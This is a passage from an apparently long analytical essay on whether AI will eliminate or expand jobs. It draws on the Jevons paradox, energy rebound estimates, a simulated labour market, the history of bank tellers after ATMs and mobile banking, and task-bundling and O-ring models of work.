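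Jevons also left household fires out of his argument. They burned about a third of the country's coal, and he expected that most of any coal saved there would be left for later generations.

### How much of a saving comes back

Energy economists now treat the paradox as the far end of a scale. Rebound is the part of an expected saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

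*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, distinguishes direct from indirect rebound. Direct rebound is the additional use of the thing that got cheaper, as when the owner of a more efficient car drives further. Indirect rebound comes through the rest of the economy. For example, the driver may spend the money saved on a flight, or lower demand for petrol may reduce its price and encourage other people to use more. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of the two.

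Suppose a driver burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year and buys a car that needs 20 per cent less per kilometre. Driving the same distance would save 200 litres. With a rebound of 30 per cent, extra driving uses 60 of those litres and the driver burns 860. With a rebound of 130 per cent, extra driving uses 260 litres and the driver burns 1,060, more than before. Total use rises only when rebound is above 100 per cent. This is the Jevons paradox, which energy economists also call backfire.

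Direct rebound equals the price elasticity of demand when the resource is the only cost and the improvement is small. A rebound of 100 per cent therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 1, at which employment holds steady. The same measure can be applied to the 1,000 tax preparers. The software would have saved 100 jobs' worth of work if demand had not changed. At an elasticity of 1.5 the trade lost 46 jobs, a rebound of 54 per cent, and at an elasticity of 3 it gained eight, a rebound of 108 per cent.

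Most measured direct rebounds are well below the 100 per cent threshold for the paradox. For home heating, home cooling and car travel in rich countries, Sorrell put direct rebound at probably less than 30 per cent, and perhaps closer to 10 per cent for transport. He expected these figures to fall as people got all the heating, cooling and travel they wanted. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, cite later work that puts most direct rebounds in rich countries between 10 and 30 per cent, along with one Canadian estimate of 63 to 96 per cent for car travel. Rebounds may be larger in poorer countries, where people are further from having all the heat and transport they want. The few studies of these countries include some direct rebounds above 100 per cent.

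Economy-wide estimates are higher and less certain. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies, 21 of which used computer models of a whole economy. Most of the 33 put rebound at 50 per cent or more. Berner and colleagues found 78 to 101 per cent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. They tracked energy use, energy prices and national output together with dozens of other economic series, and treated falls in energy use that nothing else explained as gains in efficiency. This could overstate rebound, because if some of those falls were temporary, such as those caused by a mild winter, the method would count the later recovery as rebound. Even at face value, the estimates mean that efficiency saves little energy, and hardly any of them mean that it raises energy use.

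Some economists have claimed that cost-effective efficiency gains always raise total energy use if energy prices stay the same. Sorrell judged the evidence for this claim indirect and ambiguous, and *Jevons' Paradox revisited* (Sorrell, 2009) again called the evidence for the paradox "far from conclusive". Yale researchers quoted in ECIU's *Bouncebackability* went further and called the continued attention to backfire in policy debates "largely unwarranted".

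Jevons may still have been right about steam. The low direct figures come mostly from households, which he had set aside. Sorrell thought the paradox most plausible for technologies with many uses, such as steam engines and electric motors, when producers adopt them early in their development. Unlike home insulation, such machines save labour and capital as well as energy, and so make the whole economy grow faster. AI is more like the steam engine than like insulation, which is a reason to take the labour version of the paradox seriously.

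### Lawyers' hours in place of coal

Jevons took it for granted that the paradox applied to labour. He presented his coal argument as another instance of a principle his readers already accepted, that new machinery puts labourers out of work "for the moment" but later widens employment because people buy more of the cheaper products. His example was the seamstress, whose wages he believed the sewing machine had often raised, though he gave no figures.

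*A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports a current version of the argument from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Slok predicts a "Jevons employment effect", in which AI makes professional work cheaper, the market for it grows, and fields such as law, accounting and consulting end up with more firms and workers.

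The argument is strongest for services that people now go without. Tenants in a dispute may decide against hiring a lawyer because the fee is more than the sum at stake. A small shop may track its stock in a spreadsheet because custom software costs too much, and patients may put off seeing a doctor about something minor. If this unmet demand is as large as the demand for cloth was in 1810, cheaper services could create a lot of work. Slok offers less direct evidence, citing record numbers of new businesses and a fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026. Angelo replies that young people starting companies is not the same as law firms hiring more junior staff.

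Slok's prediction is also about particular professions, so the comparable figure from energy research is direct rebound, which has the lowest estimates. The higher economy-wide estimates would correspond to new jobs anywhere in the economy, which might not help lawyers much.

Demand may already be largely met. A company that must have its accounts audited once a year will not buy a second audit just because the price halves. Angelo asks whether cheaper memos and financial models will find new buyers or whether the same clients will get the same work from fewer people. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeepers' jobs. The accounting industry as a whole grew, but the growth went to a smaller number of more highly trained accountants. The paradox can therefore hold for an industry even when the people whose tasks became cheaper lose work.

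### When AI or the customer does the extra work

Even a very large unmet demand for legal work would help lawyers only if they did enough of that work themselves. Suppose that lawyers draft 100 contracts a month at ten hours each, or 1,000 hours of work. AI cuts the time to two hours, the price falls, and people now want 1,000 contracts a month. If lawyers draft all of them, they work 2,000 hours, twice as many as before, and the paradox holds. But if clients draft 700 of the contracts themselves with an AI system, lawyers draft the other 300 and work 600 hours, 40% fewer than before, even though the number of contracts has risen tenfold.

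In 1863, every additional ton of Scottish iron took at least two more tons of coal, because blast furnace owners had no other affordable source of that much heat. Jevons considered possible substitutes in the next chapter of his book and rejected them. He calculated that the engines of the Dowlais ironworks alone did the work of 1,000 large windmills. If another fuel could have replaced coal, demand for iron would not have turned into demand for coal.

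Jevons's history of the iron trade also describes how coal replaced another fuel, charcoal. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, English ironmasters smelted with charcoal, which workers made by cutting and charring timber. England produced about 17,000 tons of iron in 1740. By 1862 Britain produced 3.9 million tons, roughly two hundred times as much, but only two or three charcoal furnaces were still at work. Almost all of the iron came from furnaces that burned coal. If AI reduces the work in each contract but every contract still needs a lawyer, demand for lawyers could grow as demand for coal did. But if clients can use AI without a lawyer, it could replace lawyers as coal replaced charcoal, even while the number of contracts grows.

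Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, argue that the paradox applies to labour only if buyers respond to lower prices and human skill remains a necessary complement to the tasks that machines take over. In their example, an office produces ten reports from ten units of software and ten units of analysts' time. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, so that neither can easily replace the other, doubling the software's quality raises output to 13.3 reports. By the same formula, ten units of analysts' time could never produce more than 20 reports, however good the software, so an office that wanted 30 would have to hire more analysts. With an elasticity of 5, doubling the software's quality raises output to 14.8 reports, and software about 2.4 times as good as the original could produce ten reports without any analysts.

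The new work may also go to other people. Steele and Cruz cite an argument by Agrawal and colleagues that AI opens skilled tasks to workers without the usual training, as satellite navigation did for Uber drivers. This may benefit the newcomers and employment overall without helping the people who used to do the work.

### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, demand grows and AI competes for the resulting jobs. It is a search-and-matching model, the standard kind for studying the time it takes to match job seekers with vacancies. It has 300 people and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. People come across vacancies slowly, while AI applicants see every vacancy at once and each apply to five firms per period. An AI worker costs 70 per cent of a human wage.

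In the simulation, firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They dismiss a person if an adequate AI is available and would save more than the cost of the dismissal within 12 periods. They add positions while the extra output is worth more than it costs. The price elasticity of demand determines how quickly the value of extra output falls as a firm expands. The results below compare 30 runs with AI and 30 without it at each elasticity.

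| Elasticity of demand | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Change in people employed | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | −21.6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | −12.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

As the elasticity rises from 1.5 to 4, the increase in unemployment shrinks by nine tenths and dismissals fall from 22 to 14 per run. Unemployment rises by 4.1 points at an elasticity of 2 when firms can expand, but by 23.7 points when the number of positions is fixed.

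But human employment never rises in the simulation. At an elasticity of 4, firms have 86 more positions but employ about two fewer people. Every elasticity in the table is above 1, which would be enough to raise employment if people did all the work and wages were the only cost. The amount of work grows, as Jevons would have predicted, but AI does all the additional work.

In this model, unemployment rises more when AI is more expensive. At an elasticity of 2, it rises by 9.2 points if an AI worker costs as much as a person, more than twice the rise when AI is 30 per cent cheaper. When the costs are equal, firms dismiss nobody, and they prefer the person if a person and an AI apply at the same cost. But they have no cheap labour to expand with, and AI applicants still fill many of the vacancies because they apply faster and more often.

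A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a result, and which of them matter most. This simulation is a counterexample to the idea that elastic demand guarantees more jobs for people. It cannot show how common markets like the simulated one are or how many jobs AI will eliminate. Wages are fixed, so people cannot keep work by accepting less pay. Each worker's ability is a single number, so no job combines tasks for AI with tasks that need a person, the complementarity that Steele and Cruz consider necessary. At an elasticity of 2, unemployment is about 32 per cent after AI arrives, but most of it existed before.

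The elasticities in the table also describe a single firm's customers. A firm that cuts its price attracts its rivals' customers as well as people who would not otherwise have bought, so its elasticity is usually higher than that of the whole market. An elasticity of 4 may be realistic for one law firm but far too high for legal work as a whole. A forecaster therefore cannot use the table to predict unemployment from an estimate for an occupation, such as Richmond's.

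## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

The bank teller is the standard example of a job that survived a machine built to do it. Cash machines (ATMs) spread across the United States for forty years, while the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 to about 600,000, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The number has fallen by about two fifths since 2010, as customers have moved their banking to their phones. People who expect AI to leave most jobs in place tend to cite the earlier rise. In August 2026, Schickling (2026) described AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase" in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary from the investment company Vanguard.

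### The machines spread and the tellers stay

Luther Simjian's Bankograph, which took deposits of cash and cheques, stood briefly in the lobby of a New York bank in 1960, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that it did not catch on. Chemical Bank opened the first American cash machine in September 1969, at its branch in Rockville Centre on Long Island. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* notes that this machine could only hand out cash, but that by 1971 customers could also check their balances at one.

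Banks were slow to install cash machines at first. Kroszner and Strahan (2007), in *Regulation & Deregulation of the U.S. Banking Industry*, put the number of machines at 9,750 in 1978, 80,156 in 1990 and 273,000 in 2000. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, reports that customers made fewer than 10 million cash machine transactions in 1975 and 10 billion in 1995.

Economists in the 1990s thought that cash machines were eliminating jobs. Employment in American banks peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and fell by more than 6 per cent by 1996, although employment in the country as a whole was growing. Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, attributed the fall to technology because growing bank assets suggested that demand had not weakened, and mergers alone reduced staff by only 1 or 2 per cent. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer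 technology*, was more cautious and wrote only that ATMs may have contributed. The idea was still current in 2011, when President Obama illustrated the loss of jobs to efficiency by saying "you use an ATM, you don't go to a bank teller", in an interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist.

Craig had counted all bank workers, but Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, counted tellers and found that their number had not fallen as cash machines spread. Writing for the World Economic Forum in 2016, he added that the number of full-time equivalent tellers, where two half-time tellers count as one, had grown since the late 1990s. Official figures for the overlapping years also show growth. BLS counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 573,740 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004*, a rise of 9 per cent in about two years.

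### Twenty, thirteen and 43 per cent

Bessen gives two reasons. First, cash machines made a branch cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Second, the tasks that the machines could not do became more valuable. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time with customers, particularly small businesses. A teller whom these businesses knew could sell them profitable services. Bessen says tellers became part of the "relationship banking team".

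On these figures, the growth in urban branches did not quite make up for the fall in tellers per branch. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 while the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, which left urban branches with 7 per cent fewer tellers overall (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the number of tellers level. The shift towards selling can't fill the gap, because the 13 already include any tellers kept on to sell.

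*Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve staff study, gives the same figures, but its 20 and 13 are employees of all kinds per branch, including managers, loan officers and clerks. A rough check supports this reading. The United States had about 90,000 bank branches in 2010, and 13 tellers in each would have made about 1.2 million, roughly double the actual number. The true figure was probably nearer to six per branch.

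A change in the mix of branch staff could therefore explain the missing 7 per cent. If tellers rose from 50 to 54 per cent of branch staff, for instance because banks moved clerical work to central offices, their number would have held steady. Hannan and Hanweck did not break branch staff down by occupation, so this cannot be checked with their data. They also did not count credit unions, which employ tellers too. They call their staffing figures "rough calculations". The census data they used give only the number of branches in each size band, such as 10 to 19 employees, and they took the middle of each band, so an error of a few per cent would be unsurprising. Bessen's count of tellers comes from census records and BLS statistics, which cover the whole country and not just urban commercial banks. These differences are large enough to explain a 7 per cent gap, but the published figures do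 not show which of them did.

A larger problem with the 43 per cent figure is that it covers only commercial banks, over the slightly longer period from 1988 to 2006. In the same years, after a wave of failures in the 1980s, savings associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, closed or sold many of their branches. Commercial banks bought a good number of these. Each purchase added to the number of commercial bank branches, but the tellers were already working there. The number of urban branches of both kinds of institution combined rose by 13 per cent.

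This makes the result worse for jobs when staff per branch is multiplied by the number of branches. Savings associations had smaller branches, with about 13 employees each in 1988 and 12 in 2004, so the result depends on their share of branches at the start. Total staff in urban branches of both kinds fell by up to about 21 per cent if that share was small, and by a little more than 7 per cent if it was large. In rural areas, commercial banks cut their staff per branch from 22 to about 14 and increased their branches by 27 per cent, so their total branch staff fell by about 19 per cent.

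The best-known account of why teller jobs survived explains why fewer were lost than the machines alone would have eliminated, but not why the number of tellers grew. Bessen's own series and the official counts both show that teller numbers did hold up. Neither relies on the branch data, so a mistake about staff per branch does not affect them.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall in branch staff from 20 to 13 the cash machine caused. Staff fell from 20 to 16 between 1988 and 1994, or 20 per cent in six years. They fell from 16 to 13 between 1994 and 2004, or 19 per cent in ten years, even though the number of machines more than doubled in that second period. If cash machines had been the main cause, one would expect the faster fall to come later. Other changes may have contributed. Craig mentions scanners that recorded cheques, better bookkeeping programs and formulas that replaced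 part of a loan officer's judgement. *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (Radecki, 1997) describes large banks replacing traditional branches with small counters in supermarkets. These counters have few employees whether or not there is a cash machine next to them.

### Why banks opened more branches

In Bessen's account, banks opened branches because branches had become cheaper. This is the same mechanism as in the cotton mills, with the bank as the buyer, and it raises employment only if banks' demand for branches is elastic enough to outweigh the saving in labour. But between 1988 and 2005 the US population also grew and became richer, and banks gained the legal right to open branches in more places.

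Hannan and Hanweck tried to separate some of these causes. They followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and compared branch growth in each with changes in its population, income, laws and competition. They allowed for fixed differences between markets and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Their findings for urban markets follow.

| Change in an urban market | Associated change in number of branches |
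|---|---|
| Population up 10 per cent | up 7 per cent |
| Real income per head up 10 per cent | up 6 per cent |
| State allows branches anywhere within its borders | up about 10 per cent |
| Return on banks' loans and investments up 10 per cent | up 3 per cent |

The number of branches also grew faster where traffic got worse, presumably because people want a bank nearby when driving takes longer. It grew more slowly where a few banks dominated the market.

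Population and income are more than enough to explain the growth in branches. Between 1988 and 2005 the American population grew by 21 per cent and total real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent, or about 37 per cent per head. Applying the study's urban estimates to these national figures gives an increase in branches of about 38 per cent, but the actual increase was 13 per cent. The calculation is crude, because the estimates come from differences between markets and may not hold for the country as a whole. Taken at face value, though, it leaves no growth for cheaper branches to explain. Something was holding the number of branches down, and cash machines may have been part of it, since customers who can get cash at a petrol station have less reason to want a branch close to home. In 1996 some analysts had predicted for this reason that banks would close large numbers of branches.

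The study does offer some support for Bessen. Markets where the number of branches relative to population grew faster than average also had larger than average falls in staff per branch, as one would expect if lower staffing made additional branches worthwhile. Hannan and Hanweck suggest this explanation, but they also suggest that new branches may have been smaller than old ones, so that opening many of them for any reason would lower a market's average staff per branch. They had no direct measure of technology and said that the association did not establish a cause.

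### Cash machines and the branching laws

The laws had long kept branches scarce. American states once earned much of their revenue from banks and protected them from competition, and some did not let banks open any branches. In 1970, according to Kroszner and Strahan, only 12 states let banks open branches statewide. Another 38 relaxed their rules between 1970 and 1994, and the federal Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed most of the remaining barriers between states. Relaxing the rules could have a large effect where they had been strict. In Illinois the number of banking offices grew by about 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 per cent for commercial banks nationally.

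Kroszner and Strahan argue that cash machines helped to bring about the repeal of branching restrictions, so the repeal and the cash machine are not entirely rival explanations. The restrictions mainly protected small local banks, whose customers had nowhere else convenient to go. Once courts had decided that a network of cash machines did not count as a set of branches, a large bank could legally reach those customers. The restrictions then protected small banks less, so they had less reason to spend money and political effort on defending them. Large banks, which could now compete in new places, pushed harder for repeal.

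Their evidence is mostly about who lobbied. States with a larger share of small banks kept their restrictions longer. A typical difference between states in that share (one standard deviation) went with a delay of 4.7 years. *The political economy of deregulation* (1997) adds that states acted earlier where small banks were doing badly compared with large ones. The timing also fits the lobbying explanation, because legislators thinking of customers should have acted in the 1950s, when people depended on their local bank, but they acted when customers already had alternatives.

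This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the cash machine. Money-market funds, which let savers keep cheque-writing accounts outside banks, appeared in the same decade, and telephone calls and travel became cheaper. Kroszner and Strahan say all of these weakened the restrictions. Their argument still means that a forecaster can't treat deregulation as a separate cause and subtract its effect from the growth in branches to find the part due to the machines. A machine that banks bought to save labour may have created jobs for tellers partly by changing the politics of banking. A forecast made in 1970 from tasks, costs and elasticities would not have included this effect.

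### Phones and closing branches

The number of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in about 2010. By 2023 about 20,000 branches had gone, according to *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan. Banks have closed more branches than they opened every year since 2010, and in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, they closed more than 4,000.

Mobile banking let customers deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone. Cash machines had already taken over most withdrawals, so this removed one of the main remaining reasons for ordinary customers to visit a branch. Narayanan and colleagues used location data from mobile phones to measure branch visits and found that they fell steeply between 2019 and 2021. The fall was steepest in areas with financially sophisticated households, which had been the first to take up mobile banking.

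Their main finding is that banks close more branches where customers readily move their money when interest rates change. They sorted branches into ten groups by how readily customers did this. Banks have recently closed about 5 per cent of branches a year in the most responsive group and less than 2 per cent in the least responsive. Customers who shop around for interest rates earn a bank less and also tend to be comfortable with banking online, so a bank risks little by closing their branch. The gap between the groups has widened since the financial crisis of 2008.

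Low interest rates are another possible cause. Hannan and Hanweck found that banks keep more branches when deposits earn them more, and rates were very low for most of the decade after the crisis. They estimated that halving what banks earn on deposits would go with about 20 per cent fewer urban branches, which is close to the actual fall. But banks kept closing branches when rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so although low rates may have helped start the decline, they are a poor explanation for why it continued.

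Teller jobs fell faster than branches. An earlier edition of BLS's *Tellers* counted 560,000 jobs in 2010, and the current edition counts 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 39 per cent. Branches fell by about 22 per cent, so the number of tellers per branch must also have fallen by about 22 per cent. Unlike before, both the number of branches and the number of tellers per branch were falling.

BLS projects that the number of teller jobs will fall by another 13 per cent by 2035, to 294,500. It expects more branches to close and the remaining ones to install new machines. Some will let tellers serve customers remotely by video, and others will issue bank cards or detect forged notes. These labour savings are like those of the 1990s, but BLS no longer expects new branches to offset them.

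Few of these losses need to involve dismissals, because many tellers leave for other work or retire. BLS expects these departures to create about 26,800 openings a year, even as the occupation shrinks by about 4,500 jobs a year. Turnover was also high in the 1990s. In Craig's figures, more than a fifth of the people who worked mainly in banking one year were no longer working in it the following March.

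Part of the decline may also be a change of job title. Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* that advertisements for tellers have dropped by almost two thirds since 2010, while banks have begun to hire "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who are expected to know about loans and to sell products. These jobs involve much of the work that Bessen had described tellers as moving into. Selling did become more important, but banks gave much of it to people whom statisticians count under other occupations. Only 4 per cent of tellers move into better-paid occupations such as loan officer, and pay for the new roles has fallen from nearly $70,000 a year in the early 2010s to about $52,000.

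### Oks on the cash machine and the iPhone

In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (10 March 2026), David Oks responds to Vice President J. D. Vance's remark in an interview that technology more often makes people more productive than replaces them. Oks argues that "there's a lot more to replacing labor than just automating tasks". Cash machines automated the teller's most common task, but people still banked at branches, and branches still needed tellers. Phones removed the job by letting customers bank without a branch, even though they did the teller's tasks no better than a cash machine could.

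To show how fast teller jobs disappeared, Oks gives counts of 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. These numbers are much lower than the official counts of jobs, and they fall more steeply, by 51 per cent in twelve years. They match a series in *Employed full time* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The two kinds of count compare as follows.

| Year | Teller jobs (BLS) | Full-time tellers (FRED) | Full-time tellers as a share of jobs |
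|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 | 53% |
| 2004 | 573,740 | 301,000 | 52% |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 | 59% |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 | 53% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 | 54% |

The job counts come mainly from a survey of employers and include part-time jobs. The full-time series comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, in which people describe their own main job, and it excludes part-time workers. About 27 per cent of tellers worked part time in 2010. Subtracting them from the 560,000 leaves about 409,000, so part-time work explains roughly two thirds of the gap for that year. The rest presumably comes from second jobs, which only the employers' survey counts, and from people who describe their work differently from their employers.

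Both series show the same decline, but the household series is noisier because few households in any sample include a teller. It shows a 15 per cent rise between 2017 and 2018 that probably did not happen. The household figure for Oks's starting year is unusually high compared with the job count, and the figure for his last year is close to the lowest point. By 2025 the household series had recovered to 183,000. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of full-time tellers fell by 45 per cent and the number of teller jobs by 39 per cent, so Oks's point still holds.

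It is less clear from the dates whether the phone caused the decline. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, the year the number of full-time tellers peaked at 342,000. That number fell by 25,000 over the next two years, when banks were in a financial crisis and hardly anyone was depositing cheques by phone. The longer decline after 2010 fits Oks's account much better.

The evidence on closures favours Oks's explanation of the decline, though Bessen's model could also explain it without a new way of banking if demand for branches had become satiated, as demand for cloth did. By 2010 most towns would have had all the branches they could use, and each later saving of labour would have reduced the number of tellers. Satiation would explain why the number of branches stopped growing, but not why visits collapsed and a fifth of the branches closed. The data on visits, however, cover only 2019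 to 2021, when people were staying at home for other reasons.

A harder problem is applying Oks's distinction in advance. Depositing a cheque by phone automates a teller's task, just as dispensing cash from a machine does, and a journalist in 1985 could reasonably have described the cash machine as a new way of banking. The two technologies had different effects because customers still had several reasons to visit a branch after the cash machine, while most had few after mobile deposits. A forecaster in 2005 could have listed those reasons and asked which ones software might remove, but predicting when would have been much harder.

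### Travel agents, and what the tellers can prove

Travel agents lost jobs when customers began serving themselves online, as bank tellers did, but without an earlier period like the one when cash machines spread and teller jobs held up. Customers used to need an agent to look up fares and issue tickets, and then websites let them do both at home. A Brookings op-ed, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019), compares the two occupations and puts the loss at more than 210,000 travel agents' jobs. People kept travelling but did the agent's work themselves, like the clients in the earlier example who draft their own contracts with AI, and a lower price for booking brought agents little new business.

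Customers at cash machines do work that tellers used to do, just as people who book their own trips do the work of travel agents. But banks owned the cash machines, put many of them in their own branches, and kept competing for customers by opening more branches, while travel agents had nothing comparable to expand.

Bank tellers became a famous example because the result was surprising, while occupations that machines shrank as expected get less attention. The teller case is enough to refute the claim that a machine that does an occupation's main task must soon shrink that occupation, but it doesn't show how often such machines have that effect.

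The case can't show that cash machines raised the number of tellers, or even left it unchanged, because we don't know how many tellers there would have been without them. The population grew by 21 per cent between 1988 and 2005, so a constant number of tellers meant about 17 per cent fewer per person, and customers were richer and presumably had more banking to do. Without the machines, banks might have employed many more tellers, or they might have opened fewer branches and employed about the same number. Comparing similar towns that got cash machines earlier and later could help to decide this, but the studies that the debate relies on don't do so. Bessen's evidence is that the national total did not fall, and he gives a plausible reason for it.

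The history of bank tellers is most useful for thinking about AI as a warning that even decades of evidence may not show a technology's eventual effect on jobs. Teller jobs peaked almost forty years after the first cash machine was introduced. An observer in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that tellers had adapted to automation, but that conclusion would have held for only about five more years.

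## Tasks, jobs and the case of radiologists

Banks kept employing tellers for decades after a machine took over the tellers' most common task. Economists have recently tried to work out when a machine that does one of a worker's tasks makes the worker unnecessary. They argue most about radiology, the medical specialty of interpreting X-rays and other scans, because computers became good at its central task while the number of radiologists kept growing.

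### Jobs that firms can split and jobs they cannot

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone and leave the person the other. If separating the tasks costs the firm little, the bundle is weak. The firm gives one task to the AI, the human job gets narrower, and employment falls if buyers want little more of the product. If separating them costs a lot, the bundle is strong. AI then makes the worker better at the job, but the firm still needs the worker for both tasks. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore have quite different prospects.

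In *The task is not the job*, a post on the newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano describes three things that make a bundle of tasks strong. The first is not knowing in advance which task a customer will need. A Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years still kept human agents, because passing callers between the model and a person would have cost too much. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The third is responsibility, because clients and regulators want to know who is responsible for a mistake when AI drafts something and a person signs it.

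The tasks in a travel agent's job were weakly bundled, since websites could take over the booking, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak. But the agents who remain mostly plan complicated trips, and average weekly pay in the occupation rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

Freelancers often sell a single task, so their bundles tend to be weak. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT to what clients ask for on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. Writing articles and marketing copy is among the most common uses of ChatGPT. Over two years from early 2023, advertisements for this work fell more than twice as fast as Upwork advertisements overall. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, could not link the two sets of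 data, so they cannot show that clients who stopped advertising had turned to ChatGPT.

AI can also change which tasks firms combine into one job. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the wage bill for a job is the total skill it demands multiplied by the total time it takes. Suppose a clinic has an expert task that takes one hour and needs skill costing 3 an hour, and a routine task that takes three hours and needs skill costing 1 an hour. One person doing both would be paid for both skills for all four hours, at a cost of 4 × 4 = 16. Two specialists would cost 3 + 3 = 6. If handing work from one to the other costs another 4, the total is 10, so the clinic hires two people.

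Now suppose AI does most of the routine task. Checking its output still takes half an hour and needs skill costing 0.2 an hour. One person doing everything costs 3.2 × 1.5 = 4.8, while two people cost 3.1 plus 4 for the handover, or 7.1. The clinic therefore gives the checking to the expert, and the routine worker loses their job. Joshua Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) finds similarly that bundling protects the top job and eliminates the less expert one.

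### Bottlenecks

Suppose that an insurance assessor spends ten hours on each claim, six on paperwork and four on visiting the property and deciding what to pay. In a 40-hour week the assessor settles four claims. If AI makes the paperwork instant, each claim takes four hours and the assessor settles ten, which is 2.5 times as many. No further improvement in the paperwork software can raise that number. In general, if AI speeds up only a share a of the working time and the rest is unchanged, output per worker can rise at most to

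1 ÷ (1 − a)

times its old level. The table shows how many times as much a worker produces at different speeds.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

If the software did the paperwork instantly instead of ten times as fast, the assessor's output would rise little, because visits already take up most of the week. The remaining human tasks now limit output, so the insurer can settle more claims only by hiring assessors or shortening the visits. If the assessor also has to spend two hours checking the software's paperwork, each claim takes six hours and output rises to only 1.67 times its original level.

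A bottleneck limits job losses but doesn't prevent them. The insurer needs only 40 per cent of its assessors unless claims increase, and cheaper assessments don't cause more burst pipes.

### When one weak step spoils the product

In some jobs a mistake at any step ruins the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer described such work in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of the product is the quality of all the steps multiplied together, so if the quality of one step is zero, the product is worthless.

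Suppose that making a product takes five steps, that each goes right 90 per cent of the time, and that the product is good only if every step goes right. Then 59 per cent of the products are good (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). If machines raise four of the steps to 99 per cent, 86 per cent are good. Before the machines, a worker who improved the remaining step from 90 to 95 per cent would have added 3.3 percentage points to the share of good products. With the machines, the same improvement adds 4.8 points, almost half as much again. There would be no such gain if the worker's output were simply added to the machines'. David Autor made the general point in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes: automating some steps raises the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain".

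Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has limited time. Suppose a job has two essential tasks, the worker's quality at each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the value of the job is the two qualities multiplied. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the value rises to 0.4 even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism and conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one at a time, overstate displacement when the tasks are complements.

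The part of a job left to people becomes more valuable only as long as the firm still needs a person to do it. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once a machine can plausibly do that part too, the effect on pay is harder to predict. The worker's contribution may be worth more than before, but the employer has an alternative and can bargain harder.

The effect also depends on which task the machine takes over. Gans cites research by Autor and Neil Thompson showing that when automation removes the routine part of a job, fewer people can do what is left, and pay can rise as employment falls. When it removes the most expert part, more people qualify, and pay can fall as employment rises. Reading images is probably radiologists' scarcest skill, so automating it could lower their pay. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, add that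 wage effects differ between people in the same occupation, depending on how good each is at the tasks that remain.

### Where the saved time goes

The bottleneck calculation holds the time for the other tasks constant, but people rearrange their work when part of it gets easier. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who has a fixed amount of time and attention and can do the job with different mixes of tasks. Someone who gets better at a task spends more time on it if the tasks substitute for each other and less if they are complements. In their formula, the time a worker gives to a task is proportional to

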